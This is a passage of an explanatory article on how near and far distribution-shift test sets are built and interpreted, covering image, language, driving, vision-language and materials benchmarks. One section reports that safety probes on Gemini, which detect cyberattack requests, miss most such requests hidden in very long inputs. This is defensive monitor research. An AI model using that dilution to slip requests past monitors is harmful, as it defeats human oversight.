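The score on ImageNet-R depends on which answers the model may give. Suppose a classifier shown a painting of a dog assigns 35% probability to the correct breed and 40% to a breed outside ImageNet-R's 200 classes. The classifier is wrong if it can choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but right if it can choose only from the 200. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* restricts the choice to the 200. In 2020, the highest accuracy Taori and colleagues reported for a model without extra training data was 57.8%.

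A single score for ImageNet-R averages over images that are some much closer to photographs than others, since a realistic painting may look much like a photograph and an embroidery may not. A model trained on images from the web may also have seen sketches in training, so researchers later made LAION-C, a set of stranger distortions.

### Images that a model gets wrong

ImageNet-A is hard to place on a scale from near to far because Hendrycks and colleagues selected its images by difficulty. They downloaded many labelled photographs from Flickr and other websites and kept those that a ResNet-50, a common image network, got wrong. The images are unaltered photographs of 200 ImageNet classes.

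Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored little better on ImageNet-A than the 0.5% expected from guessing. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. The set was thus extremely hard for one generation of models, but later models improved on it quickly.

When a test set is built from one model's mistakes, the choice of model affects the scores. Suppose two models are equally accurate on 1,000 candidate images. Each gets 200 wrong, and 150 of these are the same images. If a researcher keeps only the first model's mistakes, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores 25%. If the researcher keeps only the second model's mistakes, the scores are reversed.

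Taori and colleagues describe a similar case with text, a test of common sense called Swag, whose makers also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, while a human expert scored 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

Some video tests avoid favouring one model by finding the hardest frame for each model separately. Each test item consists of one frame and up to ten frames on either side that people find nearly identical to it. A model gets credit only if it labels all of them correctly.

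Requiring a model to be right on all 21 frames makes a drop in accuracy almost inevitable. If it had a 95% chance of being right on each frame, and its errors were independent, it would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. Real errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but the drop doesn't mean that the other frames are harder than the first.

### The engineering ladder

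Researchers can also make graded series from tables of measurements. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, built a three-step "ladder" for seven engineering datasets. For most of the datasets, they chose which rows to train on by a physical quantity, such as temperature or speed.

At the first step, they keep only rows where v is at or below a threshold and divide them at random into training and test sets. At the second step, the soft shift, they put each row in the training set with probability

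1/(1 + e^(kz)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which v exceeds its average. They set the steepness k to 1.5. A row with an average value then has a 50% chance of being in the training set, while a row two standard deviations above average has a 5% chance. The test set consists of the remaining rows, so it has more high values, but the two sets still overlap. With k = 0 the split would be completely random, and with a very large k it would be almost a clean cut at the average.

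At the third step, the hard shift, the training set contains rows at or below the threshold and the test set contains rows above it. Two datasets are split differently, one by type of engine fault and the other by date. The last column of the table shows how much the median error of 11 prediction methods grew from the first step to the third.

| What the model predicts | Training data | Hard test data | Growth in error |
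|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | up to 28 days old | older | 3.6 times |
| Heating needs of buildings | glazing up to 25% | glazing of 40% | 5.6 times |
| Power-plant output | coolest 75% of hours | hottest 25% | 1.4 times |
| Resistance of a yacht's hull | Froude number (relative speed) up to 0.35 | higher | 70 times |
| Wear in a ship's turbine | up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots | 14 times |
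| Remaining life of a jet engine | one type of fault | a second type added | 1.4 times |
| Carbon monoxide from a cheap sensor | before December 2004 | from December 2004 | 2 times |

The hard shift is not the same size in every dataset. A threshold can also matter because of how a model works, as well as how far the inputs lie beyond it. Methods based on decision trees predict a constant value beyond their training range. When Lawal and colleagues raised the glazing from 25% to 40%, two such methods kept predicting the 22.8 units of heating they had learned at 25%, while the observed average was 25.4.

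Lawal and colleagues were mainly interested in how well models estimate their own uncertainty. Each method gives a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Across the datasets, the average share of true values inside the range was between 81% and 96% at the first step, depending on the method. For the 11 methods that always give an answer, the average share was between 81% and 94% at the soft step and between 40% and 75% at the hard step. A twelfth method can return no answer, and on average it returned none for 85% of the hard test data.

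The ladder's top step includes two kinds of hard shift, and the results differed greatly between them. In the five datasets with a physical threshold, the ranges contained 46% of true values on average, compared with 81% in the engine-fault and sensor datasets. The inputs in these last two overlap with the training data, and the main change is concept shift. For example, winter weather and ageing change what a sensor reading means.

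The ladder also uses only one threshold per dataset and one value of k. Lawal and colleagues note that trying several values would produce a curve of performance against severity. But the training data would differ between steps, so each point on the curve would come from a newly trained model. With ImageNet-C, researchers can test the same model at every severity level.

### ControlledShifts

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, apply a similar idea to trajectory prediction, in which a model for self-driving cars predicts where road users will move next. They divide about 45,000 recorded driving scenes in three ways, and each way gives a benchmark:

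- The first holds out the 15% of scenes with the most background road users, meaning those that people judged irrelevant to the self-driving car. It then removes these road users from the test scenes, which ideally should not affect the predictions for the car.
- The second holds out the 15% of scenes with the highest scores for safety relevance, such as those where several vehicles cross the car's path.
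- The third turns each road map into a graph, groups similar graphs and holds out the most distinct groups.

Test inputs that differ from the training data are not necessarily harder. The held-out maps in the third benchmark are simpler than the training maps, with mostly straight roads and few crossings. A naive model that uses only the car's own past movement had a smaller error in final position on the unfamiliar maps (7.7 metres) than on the familiar ones (8.0 metres). The error of AutoBot, a stronger model, rose from 2.5 metres on the familiar maps to 3.5 metres on the unfamiliar ones.

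Navarro and colleagues give each model two scores. Quality compares it with the naive model, while stability compares it with the same type of model trained and tested on a random split. Both use the ratio

reference error / model error,

so a score above 1 means that the model did better than its reference. They compute the ratio for familiar and unfamiliar scenes, take the geometric mean of the two, and average over five measures of error. Averaging the published scores over the three benchmarks gives these results:

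| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the worst by quality and the best by stability.

### Why weak models look stable

A weak model's accuracy has less room to fall. A classifier that guesses at random does equally badly on every test set. A model can also be stable because it doesn't use the information that changes. The naive driving model takes neither the map nor other road users as input, so removing them from a scene cannot affect its predictions.

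Percentages add to the problem by making a small increase look large when the original error was small. In the safety benchmark, the naive model's error in final position rose from 10.96 to 11.29 metres, or 3%, while Wayformer's rose from 2.11 to 2.36 metres, or 11%. Wayformer's error grew by fewer metres and was still almost five times smaller than the naive model's, but the percentages make Wayformer look less stable.

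As with the accuracy gap, subtracting scores instead of dividing them can make a weak model look good. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot-control benchmark, the model π0 had the smallest drop in success rate of 17 models when the conditions changed before the robot started, at 25.1 percentage points. But its success rate under those conditions was only 38.6%, the second-lowest. MolmoAct2 dropped by 26.0 points and still succeeded 71.2% of the time. By ratio, MolmoAct2 was more stable, keeping 73% of its original success rate compared with 61% for π0.

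The stability score in ControlledShifts has a further weakness, because half of it comes from familiar scenes. Holding out the most safety-relevant scenes leaves easier ones for training and validation. Wayformer's error in final position was slightly higher on the held-out scenes than on the test scenes of the random split (2.36 against 2.33 metres), yet its stability on the safety benchmark is 1.03, which suggests that the shift helped it. The score is above 1 mainly because the familiar scenes had become easier.

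Quality is more useful for choosing a model, but it can hide important failures too. Wayformer has the highest quality score, yet on the held-out safety scenes its predicted paths came too close to another road user in 6.6% of cases, against 5.3% for the naive model. Its smaller position errors outweigh this in the average. The score also depends on which reference model is used, and Navarro and colleagues say none is obviously best.

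### Computed and collected shifts compared

Researchers have the most control over the size of a shift when they compute it. They can add increasing amounts of noise to a photograph and compare the model's answers at each level. They have much less control when they collect new images. Recht and colleagues tried to make the shift as small as possible, but a noisy measurement still made their images noticeably less clear. Dividing an existing dataset is a compromise, since the data are real and researchers choose where to split them. But other properties can change along with the chosen one. If concrete samples are split by age, for example, the older ones may also come from different mixes.

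Collected shifts are more realistic than computed ones. An algorithm can add fog to a photograph of a street, but on a real foggy day drivers also slow down and turn on their headlights. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to computed corruptions at best weakly predicted robustness on collected images.

Labels seem more reliable for computed shifts than for collected images, because each altered input keeps the original's label, which people have already checked. But that label is only reliable if the answer is still recognisable after the alteration, and at the highest severity level of ImageNet-C it often isn't. For collected images, people have to assign or check every label, and their mistakes can look like model errors.

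People can also check computed shifts. For *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, reviewers went through all 1,648 altered robot tasks six times and watched more than 82 hours of video. They corrected or removed tasks that the changes had made ambiguous or physically impossible.

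## How are near and far test sets built for language models?

Researchers usually measure how far a test set is from data they can inspect, either the language model's fine-tuning set or an existing benchmark. Pretraining data is hard to check even when it is public. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a model trained on open data, but could not establish whether that data included their test sets. Their checks were mostly inconclusive, though they suggest that the model had not simply memorised the answers. A "far" question is therefore usually one that looks unlike the model's fine-tuning data.

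### New sources for the same task

The simplest method is to keep the task the same and take the test text from a different source. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentences in the SNLI dataset (2015) are captions of photographs on Flickr. Paid workers wrote second sentences that had to be true, might be true or could not be true given the caption. For example, the caption "A man in a red coat is shovelling snow" entails "A man is outdoors" and contradicts "The man is asleep".

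MNLI (2018) uses much the same procedure as SNLI, but with ten kinds of English, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. Its training data covers only five of the ten, so MNLI also includes a small shift between training and test data. The shift is larger for a model trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, because SNLI contains only descriptions of visible scenes.

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models on 128 examples from one of the two datasets, then tested them on the other dataset and six more. The table shows accuracy for the largest model in each of two families, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%.

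| Model | Trained on | SNLI | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | SNLI | 96.1% | 86.0% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | SNLI | 98.0% | 84.1% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| OPT 30B | MNLI | 86.8% | 89.0% | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | MNLI | 81.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 66.9% |

The models trained on SNLI lost 10 and 14 points on MNLI, while those trained on MNLI lost 2 and 6 on SNLI. MNLI's wider range of text may prepare a model for SNLI's captions better than captions prepare it for other kinds of text. But the MNLI-trained models' results on SNLI varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 14 and 25 points, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

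A model can score low on a new dataset because it barely learned the task, whatever the effect of the shift. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 reached only 61% on MNLI after training on it, so its 51% on HANS is weak evidence about the effect of moving to HANS.

### Items that defeat a shortcut

HANS and PAWS, the last two columns of the table, contain ordinary words and simple sentences, yet both models do much worse on them than on test sets drawn from a different source. Each was designed to catch models that use a particular shortcut.

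McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS in 2019 after noticing that when the second sentence of an MNLI pair uses only words from the first, the first usually entails it. A model can therefore score well on MNLI by checking for shared words. HANS contains pairs for which this shortcut works and pairs for which it fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The researchers produced 30,000 examples by filling templates with different nouns and verbs. Other templates target two narrower shortcuts, which assume that a sentence entails any unbroken stretch of its words (as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced") or any complete clause within it.

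Half of the HANS pairs are true entailments, so a model that relies entirely on shared words will label every pair "entailed" and score 50%. The 59% to 67% in the table is only a little better.

PAWS, also from 2019 (Zhang, Baldridge and He), is a similar test set for paraphrases. The researchers made pairs of sentences with nearly the same words by swapping words within sentences and by translating sentences into another language and back. Some pairs have the same meaning, while others, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", do not. Models trained on earlier paraphrase data scored below 40% accuracy on PAWS. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised accuracy to 85%, which suggests that the models could learn the distinction but that the earlier data had not required it.

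Boglioni and colleagues use PAWS to test inference, since two paraphrases entail each other. PAWS is an imperfect test of this because one sentence can entail another without being a paraphrase of it. OPT did no better than guessing on PAWS, while OLMo 2 scored 67% to 70%, so the difficulty of a test set can vary between models of similar size.

### Topic and style

A change of source usually alters both what the text is about and how it is written. Arora, Huang and He (2021) separated these two changes in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. Semantic shift introduces new classes, as when a classifier that sorts news into politics and sport is given a story about cooking. Background shift, which corresponds to covariate shift, changes features such as genre or style. An example is giving restaurant reviews to a classifier trained to tell favourable film reviews from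 unfavourable ones.

They compared two ways of detecting unfamiliar text on 14 pairs of English datasets. One uses the classifier's confidence. The other uses a language model trained on the familiar text, which gives a passage the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are its words in order. A low probability suggests unfamiliar text. The language model was consistently better at detecting background shift, and the classifier's confidence was better at detecting semantic shift. A likely reason is that a change of style affects words throughout a passage, while a new topic in the same style may change only a few nouns.

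Neither method helped much on sets like HANS. The words, style and classes there are all familiar, so the detectors have little to respond to even though the classifier is often wrong.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A test set can also combine familiar words in new ways. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2020) measures how different the combinations in the test set are from those in the training set. It also introduced the CFQ benchmark, in which a model translates questions about films and the people who made them into database queries. If the training set has "Who directed Alien?" and "Did Ridley Scott produce Gladiator?", a test question might rearrange their parts into "Did Ridley Scott direct Gladiator?".

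They call the basic parts atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. Let pₖ be the share of compound k among all compounds in the training set, and qₖ its share in the test set. The compound divergence is

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 × qₖ^0.9.

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, D depends much more on whether a compound appears in training than on how often. Suppose one compound makes up 90% of the test total and another makes up 10%. If the shares are reversed in training, D is about 0.15. If the more common test compound never appears in training, D is 0.87.

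Keysers and colleagues measured the divergence between atoms in the same way, but with both exponents at 0.5. They then searched for splits of the data with very low atom divergence and a chosen compound divergence. Three types of network trained on CFQ were more than 95% accurate on a random split. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, to below 20% at the highest values.

Those networks had learned only from CFQ, and the result is now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Drozdov and colleagues reached about 95% on the hardest splits by prompting a large pretrained model to break each question into smaller ones. The CFQ training and test sets were as far apart as before, but the later model had also learned from a lot of other text.

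### Small edits to mathematics problems

Changing a few words in a math problem can leave it essentially the same or make the usual solution useless. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests both kinds of change. It starts from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as little text as possible while making sure that the answer changed. The original method still solves the first version, but the second needs a different and harder method.

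In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three and ten sets of consecutive seats, so the answer is 1/12. Seating twelve people instead would be a simple change. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the first and third speakers must each have been sitting next to the second. The three must still occupy consecutive seats, but the one in the middle must also speak second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

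Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the hard version as the original problem and answered 1/12. It solved the hard version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to this confusion.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
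| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Embedding similarity, an ordinary measure of distance, barely distinguishes the two new sets. For each changed problem, Huang and colleagues ranked all 279 originals by how similar their embeddings were to that of the changed problem. The right original almost always came first. The average reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right original always comes first, was 0.995 for the simple changes and 0.986 for the hard ones. Both sets are near the originals in wording, but the hard set is far from them in the reasoning it requires, while the simple set is not.

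Accuracy drops on the hard set partly because the new problems are unfamiliar and partly because they are harder. To separate the two effects, Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model failed the hard version after solving an easier one. From 20 errors inspected by hand, they estimate that o1-mini reused a memorised method or assumption in 40% of such failures and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25%. The samples are small, but they suggest that most of the failures had other causes, such as faulty algebra or missed cases.

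The simple changes give clearer evidence of memorisation. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's public training set and the rest from its test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the first group and 5% of the second. After the simple changes, most of which only altered numbers, it solved 7% and 8%, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. The strongest models had no such advantage on the original problems.

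These models are now old. Huang and colleagues later added DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to their leaderboard, all released in early 2025. Unchanged MATH problems have since become too easy for their scores to separate the best models. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *MATH 500* leaderboard, which uses a different selection of problems from the benchmark. In January 2026, the top score there was 96.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

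### Ten sets of questions about pictures

Vision-language models take both an image and a text, so a test set can differ from the training data in either. To build *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) combined ten existing datasets of questions about pictures. They fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model, on one of them, VQAv2, and treated six of the others as near and three as far.

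They cite the definition of near and far by perceptual and semantic similarity, but they sorted the datasets by origin. Most of the near datasets are variants of VQAv2, while the far ones are supposed to take both images and questions from elsewhere. OK-VQA doesn't quite fit the far group because its photographs come from COCO, which VQAv2 also uses.

Huang and colleagues wanted to know which method of fine-tuning holds up best under shift. Two of the methods limit how far training can move a model from its pretrained weights. If θ₀ is the pretrained weights of a layer, θ the weights after a training step and γ the permitted distance, both can replace θ with

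θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ).

If γ is 2, a layer that has moved 5 units goes back to a distance of 2 in the same direction, and one that has moved 1 unit stays where it is. FTP applies such a limit to every layer and learns γ during training. SPD applies it only to layers where the latest step works against the progress made so far, and lets the others move freely. The table compares both with ordinary fine-tuning.

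| Dataset | What is different from VQAv2 | Ordinary | SPD | FTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (ID) | nothing | 86.3% | 87.4% | 81.8% |
| IV-VQA (near) | an irrelevant object erased | 94.4% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| CV-VQA (near) | a relevant object erased, so the answer changes | 69.4% | 68.9% | 67.9% |
| VQA-Rephrasings (near) | questions reworded | 78.9% | 79.5% | 76.7% |
| VQA-CP (near) | different answers common for each type of question | 86.2% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
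| VQA-CE (near) | questions on which shortcuts fail | 71.7% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| AdVQA (near) | questions people wrote to fool a model | 49.8% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| TextVQA (far) | answers require reading text in the image | 42.1% | 43.6% | 49.1% |
| VizWiz (far) | users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 22.9% | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| OK-VQA (far) | answers require outside knowledge | 48.3% | 50.1% | 51.1% |

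SPD had the highest average on the near sets, 75.9% against 72.3% for FTP. FTP had the highest average on the far sets, 42.0% against 38.9% for SPD, even though it was more than five points worse on VQAv2 itself. A developer who relied on the near results would therefore have chosen the wrong method for the far sets. Much of FTP's lead on the far sets comes from TextVQA, where it was 5.6 points ahead, compared with 1.0 on OK-VQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that FTP's stricter limits may help on far data, but leave the explanation to future work.

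The pattern did not always recur. With the larger LLaVA-7B, SPD was best on both near and far sets. When all of PaliGemma's weights were trained instead of a small added set, FTP was best on both, by less than half a point. The pattern did return when the GQA dataset was used for training. SPD led by 0.9 points on the near set, while FTP beat SPD by 1.1 points on VQAv2, which counted as far in this test. The best method can thus depend on how far the test data is from the training data, but the evidence that SPD suits near data and FTP suits far data is thin.

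Huang and colleagues checked their groups by computing the average Mahalanobis distance of each dataset from the VQAv2 training data, using the model's embeddings of the images, of the questions and of the two together. The distances generally rose from near to far, more for questions than for images. Only VizWiz had clearly unfamiliar images. Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning fell as distance grew, with correlations of −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for the two together.

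With so few datasets, a correlation can still hide large exceptions. CV-VQA had the smallest distances, but ordinary fine-tuning scored 17 points lower on it than on VQAv2. AdVQA is also near, but it is about as hard as OK-VQA because people chose its questions for their difficulty. VQA-CP rearranges VQAv2's questions so that a model trained on VQA-CP's own training part faces different answers in the test. A model trained on VQAv2 doesn't face that shift, so VQA-CP barely affected accuracy.

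They also report the maximum mean discrepancy, multiplied by 10,000, for some of the datasets. For images and questions together, it was 20.1 for VQAv2, 20.1 to 20.2 for three near sets, 22.4 for TextVQA and 23.0 for VizWiz. This order agrees with the Mahalanobis distances, but the kernel may have been too narrow to separate the datasets well. They used 1,000 examples from each dataset, so if the kernel treats no two different examples as similar, the standard estimate comes only from comparing each example with itself and equals 2/1,000, or 20 on their scale.

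### Unfamiliar or merely hard?

Without a fine-tuning set, researchers need another reference point. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) used the outputs of two older networks, CLIP and BLIP-2, to build *OODBench*. They argue that testing on new classes makes little sense for a vision-language model, since it has no fixed list of classes and its training data probably includes almost everything. They look instead for familiar objects that training has covered poorly because they are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. A half-hidden backpack in a photograph of a busy street might qualify.

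The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about images from four public collections, two of everyday scenes and two of driving. Each item pairs an image with the name of an object that people have labelled in it. Each pair produces two questions, such as "Does this image contain a backpack?" and "Does this image not contain a backpack?", so that a model cannot gain by favouring "yes". To sort the pairs by difficulty, CLIP and BLIP-2 both score how well the image matches each possible name. A network flags a pair if the labelled name scores below 0.05 or below another name. Pairs flagged by both networks go into the hard group, and pairs flagged by only one go into the simple group. People then check a sample.

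Taken literally, the second rule flags some objects that are visible and ordinary. If a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle equally clearly, only one name can score highest, so the network flags the other object.

Most of the ten models that Lin and colleagues tested did much worse on the flagged pairs:

| Model | Not flagged | Flagged by one network | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
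| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

A drop in accuracy does not show that the pairs lie outside the training distribution, because even a model trained on millions of tiny backpacks would have trouble seeing one. Lin and colleagues also chose the number of scoring networks partly by difficulty. They tried one to four, found that accuracy was lowest with two, and took this as a sign that using two came closest to capturing what is unfamiliar to the models.

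Their better evidence comes from models with public training data. They applied the same selection rules to the training images of COCO and searched the text that accompanied those images in the training data of 50 models. A pair counted as familiar if a caption or conversation about the photograph mentioned the backpack. For 49 of the 50 models, the share of familiar pairs was at most 5%, allowing for sampling error. Only 27 models met a stricter limit of 2%.

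This separates unfamiliar objects from hard ones to some extent, because a small object mentioned in the captions would count as familiar. But the finding is narrow, because all 50 models had trained on COCO. Their training data included these photographs and surely included text about backpacks in other photographs, but it had no text linking this backpack to this photograph. The 50 models are also far from independent, since many are different sizes of the same model, including seven versions of InternVL2.5.

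For models with secret training data, such as GPT-4o, Lin and colleagues rely on the size of the drop. It is about as large as the drop for open models, which they take as a sign that the pairs are unfamiliar to both kinds of model. But pairs that were merely hard would produce the same result.

### Short and long inputs

A test set can also be far from the training data in length alone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The training inputs were short, with attack requests of under 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They tested the probes on requests placed before, after or among whole repositories of computer code. Ordinary long inputs made in a similar way averaged more than 900,000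 tokens.

| Classifier | Attacks missed, short inputs | Attacks missed, long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the input | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe averages the scores of all tokens, so a long input dilutes the signal. Suppose a request has 100 tokens that each score +5, and the surrounding text scores −1 per token. With 100 other tokens, the average is +2, and a probe that flags anything above zero catches the request. With 899,900 other tokens, the average is about −1, so the probe misses it. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but with so many other tokens the request still gets too little weight.

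The long attacks use different requests from the short ones, but that can't explain much of the change, because Gemini 2.5 Flash missed slightly fewer of the long ones. The attention probe flagged none of the ordinary long inputs, which suggests that its scores had all fallen below the threshold, not that they had become erratic. Kramár and colleagues had set that threshold using short inputs, so the probe might still score long attacks higher than ordinary code, even though it misses nearly all of them.

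## Does a test set that looks far really lie outside the training data?

A test set that looks far often does not lie outside the training data. Researchers commonly build a far test set by withholding a category, such as every material that contains magnesium, but the remaining data may include many materials that resemble magnesium compounds in the ways that matter for the prediction. Similarly, an image model trained on much of the web may already have learned from sketches and blurred photographs. Some tests go beyond the training data, usually by withholding extreme values or by measuring and reducing the overlap between training and test data.

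### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation means predicting within the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation means predicting beyond it. Suppose the correct answer for an input x is x², the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the model can only fit a straight line. The best line is x − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 0.17 in that range. But at x = 3 it predicts 2.8, when the correct answer is 9. A million more training examples between 0 and 1 would hardly change the line or its error at 3.

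The covered region is harder to define when inputs have many features. One rule is that an input lies outside if any feature falls outside its training range. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 independent features, a new example from the same source has a 999/1,001 chance of falling within the training range on any given feature. The chance that it does so on all 1,000 features is (999/1,001)^1,000, or about 14%, so this rule would count most ordinary test examples as outside the training data. Researchers therefore often check whether an input has training examples close to it in the model's representation.

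The way a model represents its inputs determines whether a new category is really new to it. Magnesium's electronegativity (a measure of how strongly atoms attract electrons) is 1.31, between those of its neighbours in the periodic table, sodium (0.93) and aluminium (1.61). If a model describes elements by properties like this one, magnesium falls between elements in the training data. One-hot encoding instead gives each element its own yes-or-no input. Without magnesium compounds in the training data, the magnesium input is always zero and the model learns nothing about it. Fu, Omee and Hu (2024), in *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction*, found that replacing one-hot encoding with physical properties improved results on OOD materials, especially when the training set was small.

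### Withholding elements and crystal symmetries

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested this on three databases of computed material properties, JARVIS (about 76,000 entries), the Materials Project (146,000) and OQMD (a million). Each task withholds all materials that contain a given element, all that contain any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or all crystals with a given symmetry. After dropping groups with fewer than 200 materials, they had more than 700 tasks. The models mostly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

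Li and colleagues withheld one element at a time from the Materials Project and scored models mainly by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the test set's average, and negative for anything worse. ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms, had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tasks. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines decision trees, did so in 68%. On a random split of the same database, ALIGNN scored 0.996 and XGBoost scored 0.979.

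Even a small training set could be enough to predict a withheld element well. Li and colleagues took about 1,200 structures made only of the six elements from chromium to copper, withheld each element in turn, and trained XGBoost on the rest. Its R² on the withheld structures was between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

Crystals with symmetries absent from the training data were even easier to predict. When the data were split by space group, the most detailed classification of crystal symmetry, ALIGNN's R² was above 0.95 for every withheld group. A slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry class while leaving its structure almost the same, so removing all cubic crystals from the training data still leaves many that are nearly cubic.

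The models did badly on a few nonmetals, mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Some R² scores for hydrogen and fluorine were negative. No single property explained which elements were hard to predict. For example, fluorine and oxygen attract electrons strongly, but so does chlorine, whose compounds ALIGNN predicted well. The failures were partly systematic. ALIGNN's predictions for hydrogen compounds were too high, but they had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they could help rank materials.

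LLM-Prop, a language model that takes descriptions of crystals as input, performed worst of the five models on most tasks with a withheld element, although it did well on the random split. Li and colleagues suggest that it treats each element's name as a separate token, much like one-hot encoding, and so may not learn how a missing element resembles the others.

### Finding the hard tasks

Li and colleagues looked at where the test materials lay in the models' representations to find out why some tasks were hard. They reduced each representation to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar points together. They then estimated the density of the training data around each test material, and counted the material as outside the training region if the density was below 0.001.

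| Withheld materials | Database | Share inside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Containing magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Containing any element from the fifth row | Materials Project | 93% |
| Made of five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Containing oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

Li and colleagues call test data statistically OOD if some attribute has a different distribution from the training data, and representationally OOD if the data also fall outside the training region. All of their tasks were statistically OOD, but only a few consisted mostly of representationally OOD materials. For oxygen compounds, the model ALIGNN had an R² above 0.9 on the few inside the training region and close to 0 on those outside it.

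*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, which introduced the GNoME models, presented success on materials with five or more elements as an OOD ability that emerges with scale. Li and colleagues dispute this. In their tests, the error on such materials was lower than on a random test set, and it fell steadily as the training set grew, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies.

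Outside the training region, more data sometimes increased the error. When Li and colleagues trained ALIGNN on larger samples of the Materials Project without fluorine, from about 100 materials to about 100,000, its error on fluorine compounds grew. With OQMD materials that contained no hydrogen, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to about a million made the error on hydrogen compounds five times as large. Errors were centred on zero with the smaller training set, but with more data the predictions became systematically too high. The model had become more closely fitted to compounds without hydrogen, though they leave the underlying cause to future work. XGBoost's error on fluorine compounds also rose with longer training, after falling for the first 20 rounds, while its error on ordinary test materials kept falling.

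The boundary between inside and outside the training data is approximate. UMAP can distort distances when it reduces many dimensions to two, and where the boundary falls depends on the density threshold. The representation also comes from the model under test, so a model that misrepresents oxygen may put oxygen compounds in the wrong place. The average error fell as density rose, but some materials in dense regions still had large errors.

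A test set made by withholding an element can also be hard for reasons specific to the dataset. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* fine-tuned a pretrained model on molybdenum alloys to predict their energy. The average error on alloys containing one of the added elements was 0.077 electronvolts per atom when the fine-tuning data excluded that element, and 0.020 when the data included some examples of it. Much of the remaining error came from chromium alone.

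Withholding a category is still usually better than a random split. *Artificial intelligence-guided design of high-entropy materials from bulk to nanoscale* points out that alloy datasets often contain families whose members differ only slightly in the proportions of their elements. A random split can put nearly identical alloys in both the training and the test set. Withholding a whole family prevents this.

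### Molecules with new scaffolds

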